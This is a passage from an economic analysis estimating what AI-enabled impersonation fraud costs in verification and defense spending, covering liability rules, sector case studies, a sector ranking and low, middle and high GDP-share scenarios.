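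Bank transfers are hard to reverse. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that sending banks in Britain recovered only 16 percent of the money in scam claims that qualified for repayment. (An APP, or authorised push payment, is a transfer the customer makes.) In the United States, The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that people who reported fraud to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 mentioned credit cards most often but lost the most money through bank payments. Cardholders can dispute a charge, which gives impostors a reason to ask for transfers instead.

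The main replacement checks are payee-name matching, software that scores each payment for risk, and delays. Since October 2024 British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. The software costs very little per payment, but banks have to run it on billions of them.

### How liability steers spending in Britain and the United States

The British rule that banks must repay most scam victims replaced a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code repaid 68 percent of what their customers lost to these scams, while other firms repaid 17 percent. Across all firms, the share repaid rose from 54 to 65 percent after the rule took effect. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a figure of 88 percent, or £316 million over 18 months. According to Frontier Economics, which the regulator hired to evaluate the policy, that percentage leaves out claims that banks judged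 ineligible.

Banks spent more on preventing fraud after they took on new liability for it. Frontier Economics estimates that the policy costs payment firms an extra £44–56 million a year, or about £1 per British adult. Of this, £31–42 million goes to detecting and preventing fraud. Firms that had rarely repaid victims were the most likely to report major changes. At one of them, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls, and the firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Firms of all kinds also began looking harder for accounts that receive stolen money, for which they are now partly liable.

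Scam losses were about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The policy cost £44–56 million, or 60 to 77 pence for each pound of that fall. Frontier Economics subtracts this cost from the £73 million and finds a net benefit of £17–29 million. If we count only resources used up, and so leave out money that passes from victims to thieves, the policy instead has a net cost of £44–56 million, minus the effort it spared thieves and victims. Protecting victims from these losses may well be worth that much.

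It is uncertain how much of the fall the rule caused, because all firms came under it at once and there was no comparison group. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates. This fits the change in incentives, but it could also have happened because some of those firms had an unusually bad 2023. On the other hand, fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because of AI.

Some fraud also seems to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international losses, and also prevented £18 million of scams that victims haven't yet noticed, the net reduction is £52 million, at a cost of between 85 pence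 and £1.08 for each pound.

In the United States, the outcome depends largely on who started the payment. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, requires banks to refund unauthorized ones. The Atlanta Fed's *Battle over Consumer Liability for eP2P* (2022) explains that the rule doesn't cover customers who were tricked into sending the money themselves. The student's case is less clear, because the thief used information he gave away. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a transfer is unauthorized if a thief starts it with details obtained by deceit.

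Wire transfers have traditionally come under a different law. A bank doesn't have to refund an unauthorized wire if it acted in good faith and followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure that the customer had agreed to, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025). Banks therefore have a strong reason to meet the accepted standard but little reason to exceed it. New York's attorney general sued Citibank, arguing that part of an online wire falls under the consumer rules. A federal judge let the case proceed in January 2025, and Citibank appealed. Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* notes that two appeals courts had earlier held that the consumer rules don't cover wires.

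Rust (2026) points out in *Statement for the Record* that American scam victims who get their money back usually do so through a provider's voluntary policy. The payment network Zelle adopted such a policy in 2023. A Senate inquiry found that the policy reached fewer than 20 percent of scam victims and repaid $18.3 million in its first six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Can Congress force banks and Zelle to cover your scam losses?* British banks repaid about £105 million every six months, although Britain has only a fifth of the US population. The comparison is rough because Zelle is only one way that Americans send money.

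US banks could become liable for more of their customers' scam losses. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes a 76-year-old PNC customer who lost $390,000. The bank says it had no obligation to intervene, but a state judge has let his lawsuit proceed. In Congress, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would extend the liability rules to "fraudulently induced" transfers.

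In *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, Singleton (2026) opposes making banks pay for losses that aren't their fault. A Wells Fargo executive has also warned that customers would make false claims. Frontier Economics found no evidence that British victims had become more likely to claim, and banks rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had taken too little care. But only 24 percent of British consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, and the rule couldn't have made the others careless. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation on the rule for December 2026.

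A customer who bears the loss can't buy the bank's monitoring software. The student could have hung up and called the number on his card, and he may now stop answering calls from his bank.

### Company payment departments

In December 2025 the finance director of an Arkansas school district received an email from a contractor about an unpaid bill. Someone, probably criminals who had broken into her account, moved the email to her trash folder. The criminals then emailed her from an address one letter different from the contractor's and asked her to pay by wire instead of by check. She sent $3.2 million, most of which the district later recovered, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026).

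The fraud relied on a plausible email, which criminals could write without AI. AI makes it easier for them to answer convincingly if the director calls a number in the email. Calling the contractor's known number instead would have cost about $15 by the earlier estimate.

The same callback isn't always worth making. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) quotes a woman whose father received an email on payday from someone posing as an employee and asking him to send the employee's wages to a different account. He was busy and made the change at once. If $2,000 is at stake, one request in 1,000 is fake and 80 percent of the fakes succeed, the expected loss is $1.60 per request. A $15 callback would cost more than it saves, but requiring employees to change their details through a secure login could cost only a few cents each time.

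Companies usually bear these losses themselves, because Regulation E protects only consumers and the British rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities. Most companies therefore already have a strong reason to check, and new liability rules for banks would affect companies' spending less than spending to prevent consumer fraud.

### Hiring for remote jobs

Cheap AI writing can make hiring worse even if every applicant is honest. A tailored cover letter used to show that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared enough to respond to it. Economists call such a letter a signal, and it is informative as long as good candidates find it easier to produce than weak candidates do.

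In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much of this signal was left after AI arrived, using 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers bid a price, usually between $30 and $250, and wrote a short proposal. A language model scored how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. Proposals copied almost entirely from the worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring.

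Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between proposals) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. From March 2024, one standard deviation was worth $14.85. The value of each point fell more, because AI had also spread the scores out. Galdin and Silbert estimate that it fell 64 percent, from about $9.20 to $3.30.

A well-tailored proposal had worked as a signal because it took effort. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less well tailored.

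Applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The average time spent on each fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes, but applicants' combined time per job rose from about 43 minutes to 68. Other changes may also have brought in more applicants. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12. If each takes two minutes to read, the extra five cost $7.50 at $45 an hour, or 7 percent of the average winning bid of $108.

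Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing. Most of the harm was therefore from good workers losing jobs to weaker ones.

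The simulation didn't include any new way of judging applicants, so the 1 percent loss comes from losing the signal and excludes the cost of replacing it. Employers were willing to pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. A $20 skills test could therefore be worth giving to a few finalists, but not to all 63 applicants.

Other studies also find that letters have become less informative, but they differ on who benefits. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also used data from Freelancer.com, found that access to the site's AI tool got workers more responses from employers and improved the letters of weak writers most. Employers came to rely more on reviews of past work, which newcomers don't have. In *Labor market signals* (2026), by contrast, AI improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because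 it mostly improved standard passages that mattered little. Recruiters who learned about the use of AI placed more value on good letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can even make skill easier to see, for instance if skilled people get more out of it.

An honest applicant who uses AI to write a letter isn't impersonating anyone, so the resulting losses don't count toward the cost of AI impersonation. But they show that a form of proof can lose most of its value, and everyone's choices can get worse as a result, even when nothing is stolen.

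Some job applicants are impostors. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote technology jobs at 309 US companies. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home so the workers would appear to be in the United States.

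The scheme depended more on stolen identities and a house full of laptops than on AI, but the FBI had warned in 2022 that applicants were using altered video and voices in remote interviews. The companies' losses are hard to measure because some of the workers did the jobs they were paid for. The greater danger is that the workers can steal data or demand money to keep it private.

Flying a finalist in for a meeting costs an employer perhaps $600. If one finalist in 1,000 is an impostor, the trips pay for themselves only if an impostor would cost the company at least $600,000. For a $30 video identity check, the threshold is $30,000, but AI weakens video checks. Since 2023, many American employers have been able to inspect new employees' documents by live video instead of in person, which makes hiring cheaper but impostors harder to catch.

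Job seekers have to check employers too. One woman in her twenties told Gallup that she had checked a company's website and its employees' LinkedIn profiles before applying for freelance work there. Everything seemed genuine, but the job was a scam.

### Insurance claims, property sales and public benefits

Insurers increasingly settle small claims from photographs and receipts, which AI can fake. Allianz said that British cases involving doctored images, documents or videos rose by 300 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Many of these cases come from real policyholders who exaggerate the damage, which is fraud but not impersonation. An adjuster's visit would catch both exaggeration and impersonation. Two hours of an average American adjuster's time cost about $108 with overhead, which is too much to spend on a claim for a cracked phone but not for a wrecked car. Insurers can usually investigate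 before they pay, so the ability to reverse a payment matters less than in banking.

In property sales, criminals pose as the owners of vacant land or mortgage-free houses and try to sell them. In a survey for the American Land Title Association, 28 percent of title insurance companies reported at least one such attempt in 2023. Sellers usually prove their identity with documents, emails and perhaps a video call, all of which AI can imitate. A court can cancel a forged deed, but the buyer's money may be gone, and the buyer, the true owner and the title insurer may spend months sorting out who bears the loss.

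Stronger checks on a home seller's identity cost little compared with the price of the home. A title company can write to the owner at the address in the tax records, or have the seller sign in front of a notary the company has chosen. If this cost $100 per sale, checking all of the roughly 4 million existing-home sales in the United States each year would cost $400 million, a small fraction of 1 percent of what buyers pay.

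Public benefits programs pay out large sums on weak proof of identity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that fraudsters took $100–135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Much of the fraud involved stolen identities, and nearly all of it happened before cheap voice cloning. States were paying in a hurry and had relaxed their checks, so the estimate shows how large losses can get when checks fail and isn't typical of an ordinary year.

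The GAO has also tested health insurance subsidies by applying for them as invented people. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had subsidized coverage that September. Taxpayers bear such losses, which are nearly impossible to recover when the applicant doesn't exist. A two-hour office visit to prove identity costs an applicant $90 in time, valued at $45 an hour, and can cost disabled people far more. An agency may demand too many such visits because it doesn't pay for applicants' time. It may also demand too few, since it is held responsible when eligible people are left without money.

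### Help desks and health care

An impostor who fools a help desk can get around even strict login checks. In 2023 an attack that reportedly began with a call to the help desk cost the casino company MGM Resorts about $100 million. An impostor also got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which estimated in 2025 that the attack would cut its profits by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. Neither attack is known to have required AI.

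Most of these losses were not money transferred to criminals. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for weeks, and that kind of disruption can cost far more than the criminals receive. Fraud statistics are therefore a poor guide to how much a company can lose when its help desk resets a password for an impostor.

A company can require a manager to confirm every reset. Suppose 10,000 employees each need two resets a year, and each confirmation takes 15 minutes each from the employee and the manager. This would cost $450,000 a year, or $45 per employee. Large companies can easily justify that, though an employee locked out on a Saturday night may have to wait for a manager to answer.

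Hospitals have the same problem with their help desks. In 2024 the US health department warned that callers were posing as hospital finance staff, getting the help desk to enroll a new phone for login codes, and then redirecting insurers' payments. Health care also uses recordings as proof of consent. In June 2025 the Justice Department charged people with using AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive medical products. It said they billed $703 million using stolen patient information and received about $418 million.

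An insurer could call a sample of patients back at a known number. If it called 5 percent of them at $15 a call, the cost would average 75 cents per claim. Checks required before treatment need more care, because delaying an urgent prescription can cause harm that a refund can't undo.

### Households and older people

Households make small decisions with very little help. In Gallup's survey of 5,173 American adults, 6 percent said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. The median loss was $500, but the average was $5,578 because a few people lost tens of thousands. Gallup estimates total losses of about $68 billion. The sample included only about 300 victims, so a few large losses strongly affect that estimate. The survey covers all kinds of scams, including purchases that never arrived, and doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

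AI weakens people's instinctive checks, such as recognizing a relative's voice or noticing that a caller's story is inconsistent. One woman who had posted about her missing cats got a call from someone claiming to be from the sheriff's department, who transferred her to a supposed emergency vet. She said the caller had a perfect answer to every question. The couple discovered the fraud only when her husband called the city police himself. Chatbots can now produce convincing answers to a victim's questions at almost no cost.

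Older people are exposed mainly because they have more to lose. Gallup found similar shares of victims in different age groups, but people over 60 account for $7.75 billion, or 37 percent, of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy 2*. The House Financial Services Committee says attempts on people in their twenties succeed almost twice as often as attempts on the elderly. That comparison is based on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, though, and the gap would also appear if older people were more likely to report failed scams.

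The best replacement checks, such as calling back on a known number or agreeing on a family password for emergencies, take a few minutes, but people have to stay alert constantly. Gallup found that 41 percent of adults face a scam attempt every day. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) gives a higher share, perhaps because its survey also covered suspicious advertisements. People aged 60 or older encountered attempts more often in that survey. If 41 percent of America's roughly 265 million adults spend ten seconds a day dismissing these attempts, the time is worth about $5 billion a year at $45 an hour. People would spend most of that time even without AI.

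### Ranking the sectors

The ranking below applies the five tests to US sectors, with 1 as the most exposed. The ranks are judgments, because the available figures cover different years and usually include fraud without AI. Each loss is counted under the sector that finally bears it, so most scams that pass through banks count under households. Hiring includes only the cost of detecting fake applicants, not the cost of reading more AI-written application letters.

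Saeri and colleagues report that experts considered finance and insurance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks in general. For impersonation, banks rank first in verification costs but fourth in losses, because customers bear many of the losses themselves. Employers have to check every finalist to find a rare impostor, so hiring ranks fourth in verification costs even though it ranks last in losses. The middle ranks are the least certain.

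| Sector | Value riding on one decision | Reliance on proof AI can imitate | Difficulty of reversing | Who mainly bears the loss | Cost of a stronger check | Rank by losses | Rank by checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Usually low, sometimes life savings | High | High | The victim | A few minutes, very often | 1 | 2 |
| Public benefits | Medium | High | High | Taxpayers | High for applicants | 2 | 5 |
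| Company payments | High | Medium | Medium | The company | About $15 per callback | 3 | 3 |
| Banks and payments | Medium | Medium | High | Customers, and banks for unauthorized transfers | Tiny per payment, but billions of payments | 4 | 1 |
| Health care | Medium | Medium | Medium for money, high for treatment | Insurers and taxpayers | Low for billing, high if care is delayed | 5 | 6 |
| Help desks | Very high | High | High | The company | About $22 per reset | 6 | 7 |
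| Property sales | Very high | Medium | Medium | Buyers, owners and title insurers | About $100 per sale | 7 | 9 |
| Insurance claims | Medium | High | Low | Insurers, then policyholders | About $108 per visit | 8 | 8 |
| Remote hiring | Medium | High | Low, except for stolen data | The employer | $30 to $600 per finalist | 9 | 4 |

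## Estimates of the rise in spending

No published study appears to estimate how much AI impersonation adds to spending on verification and defense. The nearest attempt, a short passage in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), covers a much wider range of harms. The paper is mostly about how much AI will raise American productivity, but the passage considers new tasks that bring in revenue while leaving people worse off, such as deepfakes and AI-powered attacks on computer systems.

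### Acemoglu's estimate of harmful new tasks

Acemoglu first adds up the size of the activities in which AI could create such tasks. Social media and digital advertising companies took in $460 billion, or 1.64 percent of US GDP. Spending on IT security was at least $78 billion, or 0.28 percent, and Acemoglu assumes that attackers spend at least a third as much. Together these come to about 2 percent of GDP.

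The next step is to estimate the harm per dollar, and for this Acemoglu uses an experiment on social media. College students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others used it. They would also pay $19 a month to get everyone in their network, themselves included, off the platform. Acemoglu reads this as a net loss of $19 for every $53 of revenue, a ratio of −0.36. Multiplying gives

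2% × 0.36 = 0.72% of GDP

National accounts could then show a 2 percent gain while people were 0.72 percent worse off. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives the second figure as 0.072 percent. Acemoglu calls the attempt very speculative and leaves new tasks out of the main productivity estimate.

Critics disputed Acemoglu's assumptions. In a 2024 blog post also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Acemoglu gives no empirical reason to think most new AI products are harmful. Cowen doubts that people use an AI image generator only because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist. The LessWrong forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* adds that Acemoglu's paper does not show that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones.

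Fraud is harmful whether or not most new AI products are, so the more serious objection is to the borrowed ratio. Students stay on TikTok because their friends are there, and their behavior can't be used to estimate the cost of a clerk calling a supplier back in case the original caller was an impostor. Over four-fifths of the 2 percent comes from social media and advertising, and that part is too high because it uses Alphabet's worldwide revenue of $307 billion.

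The security figures are more useful as a total than as a ratio. Defenders' $78 billion and attackers' $26 billion add up to $104 billion, or 0.37 percent of GDP at the time. All of it is a resource cost, but it covers every kind of computer attack, and most of it would exist without cloned voices. If impersonation raised the total by a tenth, which is only a guess, the added cost would be about $10 billion a year.

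### Output and the labor force in 2026

The four calculations below are original illustrations for the United States, not estimates from published studies. They require current figures for output and the labor force.

By the third quarter of 2026, American output had reached roughly $33 trillion a year, a tenth more than the round $30 trillion used so far. It was about $31.5 trillion a year at the end of 2025. Before adjusting for inflation, it grew at annual rates of 5.8, 8.0 and 6.2 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and its first-quarter and second-quarter releases.

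The labor force numbered 170.7 million in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It shrank by about 178,000 in November (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), which leaves 170.5 million.

### Multiplying losses by a cost ratio

The simplest method multiplies the money lost to AI-related fraud by what other crimes have cost society per dollar stolen. Multiplying the Consumer Federation of America's figure of $6.3 billion by 5, the ratio found for Somali piracy, gives about $32 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Multiplying Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion by 30, the top of the range for car theft, gives $1.2 trillion, or 3.6 percent.

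| Losses | × 0.26 (card fraud, defense only) | × 1.4 (online banking, defense only) | × 5 (piracy) | × 30 (car theft, highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion (FBI) | $0.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.5 billion | $27 billion |
| $6.3 billion (Consumer Federation of America) | $1.6 billion | $8.8 billion | $32 billion | $189 billion |
| $40 billion (Deloitte) | $10 billion | $56 billion | $200 billion | $1,200 billion |

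The $1.2 trillion estimate isn't credible, because both its inputs are wrong for this purpose. Deloitte's $40 billion covers fraud in general. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that identity fraud of every kind cost just over $50 billion worldwide in 2025, so $40 billion from AI in one country is hard to believe. The car-theft ratio is too high for stolen money, which keeps its value.

The result also conflicts with employment figures. At $40 an hour, $1.2 trillion would pay for 30 billion hours of work a year, or about 14 million full-time workers. That is 8 percent of the labor force, and six times the 2.3 million people in the narrow count of guarding and checking jobs. Even if software and customers' time made up half the cost, employers would have had to hire 7 million workers, and the figures show no such hiring.

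The $32 billion estimate passes this check but could still be wrong. Some of the $6.3 billion went to criminals who would have succeeded without AI, and the piracy ratio covers the whole cost of a crime instead of only the part that a new technology added. Both push the estimate up. The estimate would be too low if effective checks have already reduced the losses being multiplied. Online payment fraud is a closer match than piracy, and multiplying the $6.3 billion by its two ratios for defense alone gives $1.6 billion to $8.8 billion.

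### Adding guards and checkers

The workers in the narrow count cost about $213 billion a year, including overhead. The table shows the effect of raising their number by each of three arbitrary percentages.

| Rise in jobs | Extra workers | Share of labor force | Annual cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 232,000 | 0.14% | $21 billion | 0.06% |
| 25% | 580,000 | 0.34% | $53 billion | 0.16% |
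| 50% | 1,159,000 | 0.68% | $106 billion | 0.32% |

More than half of these workers are security guards, and companies have little reason to hire more guards in response to fake voices on the phone. Excluding guards, a 10 percent rise means about 104,000 more workers and $14 billion.

Recent hiring gives a rough idea of how long such increases would take. Employers have been adding about 28,000 information security analysts and compliance officers a year, for all reasons combined. At that pace, adding 104,000 workers would take almost four years, and adding the 1.16 million in the last row would take about 41. A 50 percent rise caused by impersonation alone would therefore require much faster hiring than in recent years.

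New checkers would mostly have to come from other jobs. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, and Rainey reports that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the previous year. With few people looking for jobs, the wage of an extra compliance officer is a fair measure of the value of the work that person would have done elsewhere. In a deep recession, the wage would overstate this loss because some of the people hired would otherwise have been unemployed.

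### Pricing the minutes

The third calculation covers all workers, not only specialists. If 170 million workers each spend one extra minute a week on checking, at $40 an hour, the cost is

170 million × (1/60) × $40 × 52 ≈ $5.9 billion a year

or 0.02 percent of GDP. Ten minutes would cost about $59 billion, or 0.18 percent. The earlier figure of $4.3 billion for the same extra minute used fewer workers, a lower wage and 50 weeks.

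The $40 is average hourly private-sector pay, rounded up from the $38.00 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for October. Adding 40 percent to the $38 for benefits and overhead, as in the specialists' payroll, would raise the cost of a minute to $7.8 billion. The 170 million includes about 7 million unemployed people, and leaving them out would lower the cost by 4 percent.

Time spent on verification can vary widely between workers, even if the average is one minute a week. A roofer or a nurse may never have to verify a change of bank details. If all the verification falls to the one worker in ten who handles payments, hiring or customer accounts, an average of one minute means ten minutes a week for each of them, about as long as the clerk's side of one callback. An average of ten minutes would mean 100 minutes a week, which is a substantial part of a job.

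Each extra minute takes as much time as 71,000 people working 40 hours a week, and ten extra minutes take as much as 708,000. That is more people than a 25 percent increase in guards and checkers would add.

Customers' time is a separate cost. There are 275.7 million people aged 16 and over outside institutions and the armed forces. If each spends one extra minute of free time a week proving who they are or checking who is calling, and that time is worth $20 an hour, the cost is $4.8 billion a year. The $20 rate is half the $40 wage, because transport planners commonly value leisure at about half the wage. At the full wage, the cost would be $9.6 billion.

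### Growth lost to lower trust

The last calculation is based on trust in other people. Zak and Knack found that each additional percentage point of trust was associated with 0.063 percentage points more annual growth. Halving this as a rough correction for unpublished studies gives 0.0315. A one-point fall in trust would then lower annual growth by about 0.03 points, and a five-point fall by about 0.16 points.

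With output at $33 trillion, a one-point fall in trust would reduce output by about $10 billion in the first year, and a five-point fall would reduce it by about $52 billion. The loss would build up if trust stayed low. After ten years, output would be about 0.3 percent lower with the one-point fall and 1.6 percent lower with the five-point fall.

These figures measure lost output rather than spending, and they overlap with the cost of checking, so they shouldn't be added to the other calculations.

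Halving the coefficient may also leave it too high. Xue and colleagues' preferred correction cut the average link between social capital and growth by 84 percent, and the same cut here would leave 0.010 points of growth per point of trust. For a five-point fall from the American level of trust, one of Roth's two methods gives a loss of about 0.1 points of growth, and the other gives roughly none. No one has shown that cloned voices lower trust in people by even one point.

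### Which assumptions matter most

| Calculation | Result | Share of GDP | What it measures | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses times a ratio | $32 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1–3.6% | Total cost of the fraud, under borrowed ratios | The ratio (0.26 to 30) |
| More guards and checkers | $21–106 billion | 0.06–0.32% | Pay and overhead of specialists | The percentage rise (10 to 50) |
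| Extra minutes | $6–59 billion | 0.02–0.18% | Paid time of all workers | Minutes per week (1 to 10) |
| Lower trust | $10–52 billion in the first year, then more | 0.03–0.16% at first | Lost output | The coefficient (0.063 to zero or less) |

In the first calculation, the choice of ratio can change the answer 115-fold and the choice of loss figure 45-fold. Better records of AI fraud would therefore help less than knowing how much companies spend in response to it. With only the two loss estimates for AI and the ratios for payment fraud, the answer still ranges from $0.2 billion to $22 billion. The top figure uses the 3.5 to 1 ratio for card fraud, which counts lost confidence.

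The calculation for guards and checkers looks more precise only because its percentages are made up. The number of workers is well documented, and leaving out security guards lowers the cost by about a third, but there are no data on what percentage to use. Estimates of the minutes spent on checking also lack data, though a fairly inexpensive annual survey could fix this by asking people how long they spend on callbacks, second approvals and identity checks. The survey would still have to separate checks made because of impersonation from those made for other reasons.

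Specialists' pay can be added to the cost of other workers' time, because there are so few specialists that counting their minutes twice barely changes the total. The result of the loss calculation can't be added as well, because its cost ratio already includes guards and lost time.

### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below add up separate costs and compare the total with that in an otherwise identical world without cheap impersonation. They describe a typical year after companies have adjusted, at 2026 prices. Specialists, excluding security guards, cost $137 billion a year. Identity software and services cost about $21 billion, the figure scaled up earlier from the British industry. The cases value attackers' effort at zero, half and all of the $6.3 billion loss estimate, because thieves are unlikely to spend more than they take. All percentages and numbers of minutes are assumptions.

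| Added cost per year | Falling | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | None | 1%: $1.4 billion | 5%: $6.8 billion | 25%: $34.2 billion |
| Paid time, per worker per week | −2 minutes: −$11.8 billion | 15 seconds: $1.5 billion | 2 minutes: $11.8 billion | 10 minutes: $58.9 billion |
| Identity software and services | 25%: $5.3 billion | 5%: $1.1 billion | 25%: $5.3 billion | 100%: $21 billion |
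| Unpaid time, per person per week | −30 seconds: −$2.4 billion | 15 seconds: $1.2 billion | 1 minute: $4.8 billion | 5 minutes: $23.9 billion |
| Attackers' effort | None | None | $3.2 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Total | −$9 billion | $5 billion | $32 billion | $144 billion |
| Share of GDP | −0.03% | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.44% |

The low case assumes that automatic checks handle most verification. Banks would compare payees' names, employees would log in with passkeys, and detectors would keep working against criminals who try to evade them, so few honest callers would face extra questions. It also assumes that many companies already called suppliers back before voice cloning became cheap. The added specialists and paid time would equal about 28,000 full-time workers.

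In the middle case, one worker in five makes an extra ten-minute check each week. Detectors help, but many companies don't trust them enough to release a large payment without a callback. Companies also hire about 52,000 more specialists, a little under two years' growth at the recent pace. The extra checks and the new specialists together take the equivalent of 193,000 full-time workers, or 0.11 percent of the labor force. The total cost matches the $32 billion from multiplying losses by 5, but this is a coincidence of the chosen inputs and doesn't support either figure.

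The high case assumes that detectors fail against criminals who test their fakes in advance, that regulators or insurers require human checks for ordinary requests, and that secure digital identities spread slowly. If all three happened, specialists and paid time spent on verification and defense would add up to the equivalent of 967,000 full-time workers, or 0.57 percent of the labor force.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives a reason to take the high case seriously for a time. In its model, an attack on a target worth V pays when its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by V. A $10 attack on a $1,000 target pays if it works more than one time in 100. By similar arithmetic, if the owner would otherwise be sure to lose that target, a $300 defense pays only if it keeps the attacker's chance of success below 70 percent. According to the paper, AI will probably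 help both sides, but attackers sooner, so defenders' costs will rise in the meantime. The paper covers computer attacks in general and doesn't estimate how long attackers' advantage will last.

If employers were paying $59 billion a year for staff to do manual checks, as in the third case, they would also have a strong reason to look for cheaper methods, and a company selling signed payment requests would have a very large market. Spending that high is therefore more plausible for a few years than permanently, unless rules require the manual checks.

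A cost of 1 percent of GDP, or $330 billion a year, is much harder to justify. Reaching it through paid time alone would require every worker to spend 56 more minutes a week on checking.

None of the cases includes abandoned deals, because nobody knows how many there are. The omission could become large if companies refuse to deal with new suppliers at all.

There are also no data on how likely each case is, so the outer cases don't mark the ends of a statistical range, and the middle case isn't necessarily the most likely.

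### When cheaper checks lower spending

Total spending on verification could fall even while impersonation gets worse. Acemoglu lists establishing the identity of someone locked out of a computer system among the tasks that AI can easily learn, because the task has the clear goal of letting in only authorized people. He assumes that AI saves 27 percent of labor costs on easy tasks. If American workers now spend five minutes a week on verification, as in the earlier illustration, that time is worth about $29 billion a year at $40 an hour, and the saving would be $8 billion, which is more than the entire added cost in the low case.

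The 27 percent saving comes from experiments on writing and customer service, where nobody was trying to fool the software, so the saving on identity checks may be smaller. It may also be smaller because software can find more problems than people can deal with. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues say that AI speeds up security work such as reviewing code and sorting reports of weaknesses, but that its warnings are useful only if someone can act on them.

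Estimates of harm often leave out savings to defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, sets the benefit to defenders at zero and therefore treats its result as an upper bound. It says a corresponding model of the defensive gains is needed.

Impersonation can add to spending even when total spending falls. If AI saves $8 billion and impersonation adds $5 billion, total spending falls by $3 billion. Impersonation still costs $5 billion, because most of the $8 billion would also be saved in a comparison world without cheap AI impersonation.

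The added cost can be negative, as in the "falling" column, only if impersonation leads companies to adopt cheaper checks that they would otherwise have put off. Suppose a company makes 1,000 callbacks a year at $15 each. If its managers, alarmed by cloned voices, replace the callbacks with signed requests that cost $3,000 a year to run, the company saves $12,000 a year. A company that used to trust voices without calling back would spend $3,000 more. If every company is one of these two kinds and all of them switch, total spending falls as long as more than one in five used to make callbacks.

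The saving can be attributed to impersonation only for the years in which the company would otherwise have kept its old procedure. If the company would have adopted signatures two years later anyway, impersonation accounts for a saving of $24,000, minus the extra cost of switching in a hurry. The "falling" case therefore describes a few years at most, and it requires suppliers and customers to adopt the new system too. If half of a company's suppliers can't sign their requests, the clerk still has to call them back, and the company pays for both systems.
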